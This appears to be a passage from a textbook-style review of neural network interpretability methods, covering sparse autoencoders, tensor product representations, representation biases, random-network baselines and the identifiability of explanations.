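In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to pass five features through two hidden units and reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the networks kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the networks represented all five as directions arranged in a pentagon.

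The evidence for superposition in large language models is less direct. We would expect polysemantic units if the hypothesis is true, but Victor Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that they can also develop in networks with enough units for every feature. Barez and colleagues therefore still call superposition a hypothesis for these models.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does use superposition, we need a way to find its feature directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a fixed network. It has one hidden layer, which is wider than the layer it analyses. For an activation vector h, it computes

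z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. The output ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from these features. A vector with 4,096 entries might have 32,768 candidate features, of which only a few dozen are active for any one input.

The usual training objective is to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

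The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, scaled by the constant λ. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it can't guide small adjustments during training. Researchers usually also fix the length of each feature direction at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making any feature inactive, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

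The penalty makes the strengths too small. Suppose h is exactly one feature direction with a strength of 1. If the autoencoder gives it a strength of z, the objective is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. One keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to 0, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

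To name a feature, a person or another language model examines the inputs that activate it most and suggests what they have in common. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features from one of the company's Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased that feature's strength, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Features like this are usually easier to interpret than single units.

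### Doubts about the features

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on chance, which makes them less useful. Barez and colleagues report that when the autoencoder is retrained on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot.

The features also change with the size of the list. A small sparse autoencoder may have one feature for the word "bank", while a larger one has separate features for investment banks and river banks. This is called feature splitting. It may reveal a real distinction, but it may also produce features that detect only particular words. The method provides no way to tell which list size is right.

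In a related problem called feature absorption, a general feature is inactive where it should be active. The word "short" starts with S, so we might expect a general "starts with S" feature and a specific "short" feature to be active together. If their directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to build part of the general feature into the specific one. The "starts with S" feature then stays off for "short", so anyone who uses it to detect words that start with S will miss that word.

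These are examples of an identifiability problem, because more than one list of features fits the same activation vectors. Take three directions in two dimensions: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2, 1) equals both 2a + b and a + 1.41c. Both sums are exact and use two features each. The strengths add up to 3 in the first sum and 2.41 in the second, so the training objective favours a and c even if the network built the vector from a and b. If the true directions were close enough to perpendicular and few were active at once, there would be only one sparse solution. Barez and colleagues think this condition probably doesn't hold in large language models, whose features are often related.

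Part of each vector also remains unexplained. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced vectors in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers at Anthropic used a related method to replace a larger part of an 18-layer model, and the modified model's most likely next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. They could make the two models match exactly on a given prompt, but only by adding back the errors, which are the part the features don't explain, and holding some of the model's other calculations fixed.

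Some representations don't fit the method at all because they are not single directions. The months lie around a circle, so a month's position depends on two directions, neither of which stands for "May". In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a clearer exception in recurrent networks they had trained to repeat a sequence. These networks recorded a token's place in the sequence by the size of its contribution to the vector, not its direction.

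Supporters reply that although individual features vary between seeds, broader groups of related features are more consistent, much as NETtalk's cluster trees were more stable than its units. Researchers can also test a feature by removing it to see whether the associated behaviour disappears, activating it alone to see whether the behaviour appears, and checking that nothing else changes. These tests are important because sparse autoencoders can find seemingly meaningful features even in networks with random weights. Other researchers have retrained language models together with a sparse autoencoder whose directions must be at right angles to one another. This makes the features much easier to identify, but they then describe the retrained model, not the original.

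In 2026 sparse autoencoders are still a standard tool for exploring what a network might represent. Barez and colleagues recommend treating the features as one workable approximation among several and reporting how many reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed. They suggest that a probe or another method trained on labelled examples may be more reliable when researchers already have a concept in mind.

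### The binding problem

Even a perfect list of features would leave out how they fit together. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2), the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1) and the vector for "chase" is (0, 1). Their sum is (4, 4), whether the sentence is "cats chase dogs" or "dogs chase cats". Word order doesn't change the sum, so a plain sum can't represent who chases whom. The binding problem is the question of how a network can connect each item with its position or role.

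A language model could have a separate feature for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would then need a feature for every word in every position. What it learned about cats as subjects would also not carry over to cats as objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity is based on this difficulty.

Smolensky's solution, published in full in 1990, gives each role its own vector. He called the item that occupies a role its filler. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector and arrange the results in a table. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. The sum of the tables for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

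We can leave out the verb, which has the same role in both sentences. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1). We write each table below as two rows separated by a semicolon.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ⊗ its filler | (1, 1; 2, 2) | (3, 3; 1, 1) |
| Object ⊗ its filler | (3, −3; 1, −1) | (1, −1; 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2; 3, 1) | (4, 2; 3, −1) |

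The sums are different, and we can recover the filler of any role from them. We find the subject of the first sentence by taking the dot product of each row with the subject role and dividing by 2, the squared length of that role's vector. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for "cats". The object role gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the vector for "dogs". Recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they point in different directions but not at right angles, we need a slightly different calculation.

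A trained network has no reason to arrange its activations as a neat table. The version of the formula used in recent work therefore allows a further transformation:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a filler vector, rᵢ is its role vector, W is a table of weights and b is a fixed vector. W can reorder, rotate, stretch or compress the result. For example, if we write the table for "cats chase dogs" as the vector (4, −2, 3, 1), double its first entry, swap the last two and add 1 to each, we get (9, −1, 2, 4), which still contains all the information even though the structure is no longer visible.

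### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Smolensky proposed the formula as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky among them, tested whether ordinary networks learn to use something like it by themselves. Their method, DISCOVER, works on a network with two parts: an encoder, which turns the input into an activation vector, and a decoder, which produces the output from that vector. It has three steps:

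1. Choose a hypothesis about the roles, such as each letter's position in a list.
2. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. Give the formula's vectors to the decoder and count how often the entire output is correct.

DISCOVER has to reproduce everything in the vector that the decoder needs, whereas a probe can succeed by finding one property. DISCOVER can also fail because the formula is very restrictive. For instance, if each letter's role is its position from the left, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. A network could easily learn a code in which this equation does not hold.

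McCoy and colleagues first trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. (Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and end of the list, so QMZVR becomes QRMVZ.) They used four designs: a feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer, and a transformer whose decoder could read only one vector. They trained ten copies of each design on each task and tried five kinds of role on each copy.

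The most successful roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. With these roles, average accuracy was 97.3% for the worst combination and above 99% for the other 11. Positions from one end alone worked better when they suited the task. For example, positions from the right were nearly enough for the recurrent network that reversed lists, while positions from the left did badly. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, failed on all three tasks, but it did much better on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

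The number of available roles doesn't explain these results. Positions from both ends require 21 roles, while describing each letter by its two neighbours allows 729, yet the neighbour roles did worse in every case. But success with positions from both ends doesn't prove that a network uses both, because the formula could fit a network that counts only from the left without using the extra information.

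### From letter lists to language models

A language model has one vector per layer for each token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark, but no single vector for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for a full stop might summarise the sentence before it. They tested this on seven models with publicly available weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They trained a separate decoder for each model to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector.

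The decoders were always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", even when McCoy and colleagues replaced the models' vectors with the formula's. For lists of three to five nouns, the formula's vectors worked about as well as the models' own. Oddly, the decoder for the middle layer of GPT-OSS reconstructed 71% of more complicated sentences from the model's own vectors but 96% from the formula's, although its training had included none of the formula's vectors.

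McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that the decoder learned to rely on a structure that the model's vectors contain only in a noisy form, and that the formula supplies a clean version of it. This is plausible, but the formula also receives every word and its position directly, so it can restore details that the model's own vector has partly lost. The experiments also don't show that the language models themselves use this structure, because a newly trained decoder read the vectors.

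For a direct test, McCoy and colleagues turned to GPT-OSS alone and gave it six tasks from four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** problems such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises.
- **Computer code:** predicting the output of a short program that changes a list.
- **Language:** turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question.

They replaced the vectors for the changing part of the prompt at every layer and let GPT-OSS continue from there. The best roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective that describes the object" in a sentence or "second letter of list x" in a program. Each token's vector also had to include the earlier tokens, each with a role that depended on its relation to the current token.

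| Vectors replaced | Correct with the network's own vectors | Correct with the formula's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-list networks | Nearly 100% | 97.3% for the worst combination, above 99% for the rest |
| Seven language models, simple sentences | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, middle layer, complicated sentences | 71% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS, six tasks | 76% on logic, 94% on passives, above 96% on the rest | At most 2.4 points below the model's own score |

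The last row is the strongest evidence in the table, because GPT-OSS itself had to use the substitute vectors. These results would have been unlikely if the formula had missed much that mattered for the tasks. But McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that a simple program could do perfectly, and used their knowledge of each task to choose the roles. We don't yet know whether the formula would do as well on ordinary conversation, where nobody can list the roles in advance.

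### Changing one part at a time

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, we should be able to replace one pair without changing the others. In the example above, the vector for "cats chase dogs" is (4, −2, 3, 1). Suppose "birds" is (2, 0). Subtracting "cats as subject", (1, 1, 2, 2), and adding "birds as subject", (2, 2, 0, 0), gives (5, −1, 1, −1), the vector for "birds chase dogs". The object is still "dogs", even though all four numbers have changed.

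McCoy and colleagues made changes of this kind to the networks' own vectors, using pairs calculated from the formula. In the list networks, these changes almost always had the intended effect. On GPT-OSS, they tried 31 types of change across the six tasks, with an average success rate of 90.3%. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 in the vectors should change the answer from −14 to −34. Changes of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time.

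They could also move an item to a different role. After they moved an adjective from the object to the subject, GPT-OSS treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if it were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". This worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 89% of the time for whole prepositional phrases, such as "near the gardener". Changing a word's own vectors was nearly enough to replace it, but moving a word also required changing the vectors of later words, which suggests that information about structure is spread more widely.

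An adjective's grammatical role usually changes along with its place in the word order, so these edits might have changed only the order. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

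If only word order mattered, the edit for either sentence should also work on the other. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on their own sentences. Swapped edits succeeded at most 7% of the time in 12 of 16 comparisons, and 38% to 61% of the time in the other four, all of which involved relative clauses such as "who the professor stops". GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical structure, though word order still seems to have some influence in these harder sentences.

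### Words in new roles

A good fit doesn't prove that a network binds fillers to roles in a regular way. If the filler and role vectors are large enough, the formula can in effect store an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building a network that used an unrelated random vector for each pair and showing that DISCOVER fitted it well.

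They therefore left some pairs out when fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data might include C in every position except third, and the formula would then be used to predict the network's vector for a list with C in third place. The prediction can be accurate only if the network represents "C in third place" in a way that follows from how it represents C elsewhere and other letters in third place. The formula failed this test on the network with unrelated vectors, as it should.

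Even without regular binding, the formula might get some lists right by elimination. If three letters are in new positions, the decoder could place the others correctly and guess the order of those three, with a 1 in 6 chance of being right. With n new pairs, the chance is 1 in n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). The formula did clearly better than this for every kind of list network except the transformer that interleaved lists. It also did so for all seven language models, apart from the earliest layer in some cases, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

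The results for language models depended on an extra penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needed. In tuning runs on three of the models, accuracy with five new pairs was 0% without this penalty and 86–90% with it. The penalty can't create regularities that the network lacks, but these results show that a close fit alone is often not enough to find them.

These pairs were withheld only from the formula. The networks had been trained on them as usual, so the test doesn't show that a network can handle a word in a role it has never seen. Networks are often bad at this. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce regular representations only for the combinations it includes.

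### Approximate symbols

The formula's fillers and roles are much like symbols because they can be paired in different ways. Some researchers have argued that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that networks must implement a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's intermediate position, which they call limitivism. It holds that networks only approximate symbol systems in practice, though they might match them exactly in some ideal limit.

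The substitutions and edits are good evidence that networks such as GPT-OSS use something like symbols on these tasks. The evidence that these symbols are only approximate is weaker. McCoy and colleagues point to the 90.3% success rate of their edits, since a true symbol system should respond correctly every time. But edits can also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the formula fits poorly. The gap between 71% and 96% on complicated sentences supports their view more directly, if their explanation is right.

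The other major ways researchers have proposed to bind fillers to roles in a vector are all special cases of the formula W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. DISCOVER can therefore show that a network uses some code of this form, but not which one. It also doesn't explain how the network computes its vectors, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that any network calculates a tensor product.

### Number variables in small networks

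A variable in a computer program is also a kind of role, because it can hold different values at different times. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) looked for variables in small networks trained to count. Each network received 1 to 20 "demonstration" tokens and then a signal, after which it had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. Nobody gave the networks symbols for the numbers, and the training data left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17.

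One program for this task keeps a single count, which goes up by 1 for each demonstration token and down by 1 for each response token. Another keeps two counts and stops when they are equal. A third recounts all the tokens at every step instead of keeping a running count. Like the two XOR networks, these programs all give the same answers.

Grant and colleagues tested the programs with distributed alignment search, which searches for a rotation of the activation space after which some of the coordinates hold one variable, such as the count. The researchers then copied those coordinates from one run of the network into another and rotated the resulting vector back. If the network has seen three demonstration tokens and receives the count from a run with five, it should produce five responses.

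For example, suppose a layer has two units, and the sum of their activations represents the count while the difference represents something else. If the vectors in the two runs are (3, 1) and (4, 4), the sums are 4 and 8 and the differences are 2 and 0. Replacing the first run's sum with the second's gives a sum of 8 and a difference of 2, which is the vector (5, 3), so changing one variable has changed both activations.

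In recurrent networks, Grant and colleagues found a single count that went up and then down. They call it symbol-like because it could be exchanged between runs, but also graded because it behaved partly like a continuous quantity rather than the exact whole number in a program. Small transformers solved the same task by going back over the earlier tokens at each step. The match between a network and a program was sometimes very close, sometimes approximate and sometimes absent, and small changes to the task could make a large difference.

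This supports the idea of approximate symbols, using a different method and much simpler networks. The choice of hypothesis also matters, because a researcher who looked only for a running count would find it in the recurrent networks and might wrongly conclude that the transformers had no orderly way of solving the task.

### Representations that a model can put into words

DISCOVER and distributed alignment search both require researchers to guess the parts in advance, while a sparse autoencoder finds parts that someone then has to name. Researchers can also name parts using the language model's own vocabulary. A simple way to do this is the logit lens, which takes an activation vector from the middle of the model and applies the weights that normally turn the final vector into predictions of the next word. This gives a list of words that the model would already predict from that vector.

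In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the term "J-space" in work on verbalizable representations, meaning those that a model can put into words. Barez and colleagues group this work with the logit lens and other methods that describe activations by the words they make more likely. These methods don't need a list of roles or separate labels, but they can only describe what words can express. In 2025 John Hewitt and colleagues argued that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. A tensor product formula or a rotation could still describe such a concept, but a researcher would first have to think to look for it.

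## What statistical descriptions miss and what they wrongly find, from 2017

Researchers usually can't check a description of a hidden layer, because nobody knows in advance how the network works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers had designed and fully understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the microprocessor in the Apple I, that tracks all 3,510 of its transistors. The simulated chip started up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

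### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording first switched off one transistor at a time. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. The other 385 stopped one or two games. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that have nothing to do with any particular game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the results that the chip has transistors specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong.

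Other methods gave results that were true but unhelpful, or wrong. The switching rate of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although those transistors do not directly set it. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. This correctly suggested that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But for Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with 25 known signals. One component closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

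An engineer would say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and activates the circuits required to carry it out, such as an adder made of logic gates. None of the analyses led to this description, even though the data were complete and free of noise.

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that they had studied only the start-up of three games. They thought switching off transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. They also warned against generalising from processors to brains, but a chip should be easier to understand, since it is smaller, has only one type of transistor and always behaves the same way.

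### One easy property and one hard one

A trained network allows a closer test, because researchers can choose what it has to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a feedforward network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to repeat one input, and the other had to give the parity of four different inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. After training, both outputs were correct for every list in a separate test set.

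They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explains. For a property with two values, this means averaging the activation vectors for each value and finding how much of the layer's variance comes from the difference between the two averages. If a fraction p of the inputs have the property, the averages are a distance d apart and the layer's total variance is V, the share is

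p(1 − p)d²/V

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. The share of variance a property explains depends on the square of the distance between its averages, so the averages for the easy property were about three times as far apart as those for the hard one. Yet the two properties had equivalent roles at this point in the network, because each determined one output and both outputs were always correct.

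A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and hardly any trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the easy output was always right, but the hard output was no better than chance. It improved on chance only when they kept at least four. The two XOR networks with hand-picked weights also had the answer on the component with less variance, but this network learned its weights from examples.

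### Why the easy property explains more variance

The easy property explained more variance partly because the network learned it first. The network learned it almost at once, and the variance explained by the easy property kept growing while the network learned the hard one. To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained other networks on the hard property first. This narrowed the gap, but the easy property still explained more variance.

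The rest arises because a hard property can be computed in several ways. A network can copy a single input in essentially one way, apart from rotating or stretching the code. Parity has several solutions that can't be converted into one another by rotating or stretching, as with the two XOR networks, which discard different information. If a hidden layer contains pieces of several solutions, much of its activity may help to compute parity without varying directly with the final answer.

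Lampinen and colleagues tested this by giving each of the 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs its own label and measuring how much variance all the labels explained together. This total includes variance from any code for those inputs, not only from the finished answer. A large gap remained when the network had learned both properties at the same time, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard property first. In some of those cases, the hard property explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

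Properties present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the variance of a yes-or-no property is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. In transformers that gave their answers one after another, properties that came earlier in the output usually explained more variance.

The bias towards easy properties is common but not universal. In one experiment, image networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although they had learned colour first. Training with a popular method called Adam while randomly silencing units could also produce a slight bias towards the hard property.

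### Misleading similarity scores

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between activation vectors, so a property with high variance can dominate the score. Suppose a hidden layer varies in only two directions, one for an easy property and one for a hard property, and the easy property has ten times the variance. If two inputs that differ only in the hard property have a squared distance of 1, two that differ only in the easy property have a squared distance of 10. Over many random pairs of inputs, the layer's squared distances correlate at 0.995 with those of a network that computes only the easy property, but at 0.10 with those of one that computes only the hard property.

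Experiments gave similar results. Lampinen and colleagues describe a comparison in which networks trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks that computed several hard properties were less similar to other networks with exactly the same task than to networks that computed easy properties of the same inputs.

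A measure that ignored variance and gave every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem, because it would mostly compare directions that don't affect the output. The network with 32 inputs has two outputs, and each depends on one weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so at most two directions in that layer can affect them.

### Why interventions don't complete the list

Interventions can confirm that both properties matter. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between activation vectors with and without a property, then added or subtracted multiples of it. Shifting the layer's activations along the easy property's direction reversed every easy answer and no hard ones. Shifting them along the hard property's direction did the opposite, unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller shift, as we would expect if the averages for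 the hard property are closer together.

But Lampinen and colleagues knew which properties to test because they had designed the task. Someone who chose targets from a plot of the first two components would find only the easy property. An intervention would then correctly confirm that the network uses that property, but it would not reveal the other one. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the effects of others, making it appear to be the only cause of a behaviour.

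As one remedy, Lampinen and colleagues suggest describing the network's behaviour completely and checking that the known features account for all of it. This is simple with two outputs, because the easy property plainly doesn't explain the second. It is harder with a large language model, because nobody has a full list of its behaviours.

### One function, almost any hidden layer

Even a complete description of behaviour would leave the hidden layer largely undetermined. In the linear network that learned about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, we could stretch the hidden layer along one direction without changing any output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full range of such changes for linear networks with one hidden layer.

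In a linear network with one hidden layer, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ is the table of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ is the table of weights out of it. We can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any reversible transformation and Q⁻¹ undoes it. The hidden vector changes from W₁x to QW₁x, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. For a task about the positions of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still performed the task perfectly.

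Conversely, networks with identical hidden layers can compute different functions. In solution A to XOR, changing the output weight of hidden unit 2 from −1 to 0 makes the network compute OR but leaves its four hidden vectors unchanged. Every similarity measure would give the two hidden layers a perfect score.

Some solutions are much more constrained. If the sum of the squared weights is as small as possible, the data determine the distances between hidden vectors, so solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement. The same is true if the network minimises the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights. In the hierarchy task, these solutions placed related items close together. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific, and call those that depend on an arbitrary choice of weights task-agnostic.

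Neither good performance on new inputs nor resistance to input noise requires a task-specific representation. In a linear network, both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every choice of Q. The effect of noise in the weights, however, also depends on the individual weights. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has to copy its input, so its two weights must multiply to 1. The weights could be 1 and 1, or 3 and 1/3. If each weight has an independent random error of about 0.1, the typical output error for an input of 1 is about 0.14 with the first pair and 0.30 with the second. A network that has to tolerate such errors therefore needs balanced weights, which also fix the size of its hidden activations.

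Braun and colleagues found the same principles in simulations of nonlinear networks. They concluded that similar hidden layers may reflect shared computational advantages, such as resistance to weight noise, as well as a shared function.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Lampinen and colleagues use it to show how different a system's representations can look from what the system computes.

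In 2010, Marten van Dijk and colleagues published an encryption scheme simple enough to try by hand. To encrypt a 0 or 1, we add a small random even number and a random multiple of a secret odd number. If the secret number is 101, we could encrypt a 1 as 1 + 4 + 707 = 712 or as 1 + 2 + 1,212 = 1,215. To decrypt a number, we divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd. The remainders here are 5 and 3, so both numbers stand for 1, even though 712 is even and 1,215 is odd.

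Adding the two encrypted numbers gives 1,927. Its remainder is 8, which is even and so stands for 0, the XOR of 1 and 1. Multiplying them gives 865,080, with a remainder of 15, which stands for 1, the AND of 1 and 1. XOR and AND, together with a constant 1, are enough to build any Boolean function. A computer can therefore do the calculation without knowing the secret number. (The remainders grow at each step and must stay below the secret number, so practical schemes use much larger numbers and a way of shrinking the remainders.)

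A linear probe could not decode these bits reliably, although they are present and every step depends on them. This doesn't mean trained networks work the same way. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such computational demands may lead real systems to use simpler codes.

### Findings in random networks

Statistical methods can also find structure that training didn't produce. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared related to the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

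Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activation vectors of the tokens in each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted which it was better than chance on sentences it hadn't been trained on.

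Chance can explain some of the correlations. With 300 sentences, any correlation beyond about ±0.11 passes the usual 5% test, so a researcher who checks 100 unrelated components should expect about five to pass. The probe's success probably has a different cause. Random weights still give different words different vectors, so the average vector for a sentence contains traces of words such as "great" and "terrible". The probe can learn what those traces mean from its own training labels. Sentiment can therefore be decoded from this network even though the network has learned nothing about it. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues could decode their easy property with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network.

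Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders have the same problem, citing a 2025 study of random transformers by Thomas Heap and colleagues. A convincing label for a feature is therefore not enough to show that the language model learned the corresponding concept.

### Several explanations of one behaviour

A circuit is a part of a network that produces some behaviour by itself. Researchers usually look for one by removing units or connections and checking whether the behaviour remains. Earlier in 2025, Méloux and colleagues had searched small networks exhaustively and shown that several incompatible circuits can pass this test for the same behaviour.

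For example, we can put both solutions to XOR into one network. It has four hidden units: the OR and AND units from solution A, and the two units from solution B, each of which turns on when only its own input is on. The output unit gives the AND unit a weight of −1 and the others a weight of 1, with a bias of −0.5. Its sum is 1.5 when the answer is 1 and −0.5 when the answer is 0. If we turn off solution B's units, the sums are 0.5 and −0.5, so every answer is still right. The same happens if we turn off solution A's units instead.

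This network has two smallest circuits, solution A and solution B. Each correctly describes how some of the units can produce the answer, but neither describes the whole network. Removing either pair of units makes no difference to the answers, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither pair contributes. Tom McGrath and colleagues reported a similar problem in language models in 2023. They found that removing important components had less effect than expected because other parts compensated, which they called the hydra effect.

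Another approach, causal abstraction, starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for its variables in the network's activations, as in the search for number variables in small counting networks. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation between activations and variables can be as complicated as we like, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task. Their proof assumes that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, that every layer can still lead to every possible output, and that the layers have enough distinct states to hold the algorithm's variables.

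Under these assumptions, the translation can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the hidden vector, calculates the variable's value itself and finds a vector that leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues also obtained perfect matches in experiments with randomly initialised language models that couldn't do the task. The proof doesn't cover a search that allows only rotations, like the one in the counting networks, because a rotation can't store an arbitrary table. But such a search assumes that the network represents its variables linearly.

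### Identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different observations. If P_θ is the distribution of observations for the parameter value θ, the condition is

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

If two values predict exactly the same observations, no amount of data can show which is right.

Méloux and colleagues extend this definition to explanations of networks. A researcher has to choose the kinds of explanation to consider, a set of questions about the network (with a weight for each), and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The total error of an explanation e is then

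L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where the average covers all the questions q. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has decided to ignore, such as rotations of the activation space.

Suppose the candidate explanations for the network with both solutions to XOR are solution A, solution B and the two combined, and we ask only for the output for each input. All three candidates have zero error, so the task is not identifiable. If we also ask what happens when solution A's units are off, the first candidate wrongly predicts that the output is always 0. Asking the same about solution B's units rules out the second candidate, leaving only the combined network. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the candidates as well as on the network. More questions can distinguish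 more candidates, but they require more experiments.

Whether a claim is identifiable also depends on its exact wording. The effect of turning off a particular unit for a particular set of inputs is identifiable because we can measure it directly. But if other units could do the same job, we can't identify that unit as the place where the network carries out a computation.

### The randomised-control test

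Méloux and colleagues propose a simple test for structure that would appear even without training:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but new random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each copy, including training a new probe.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and call this number k.
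5. Calculate p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

If none of 99 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If two do, p = 0.03. The formula adds 1 because the trained network counts as one more draw. If training made no difference to the score, each of the 100 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would score highest 1% of the time.

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random copies, so their smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. That is just below the usual limit of 0.05, but too high once the limit is corrected for multiple tests. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and corrects by dividing the limit by 12 needs at least 239 random networks. Alternatively, the researcher can run a single test that compares the network's best score across layers with each random network's best score.

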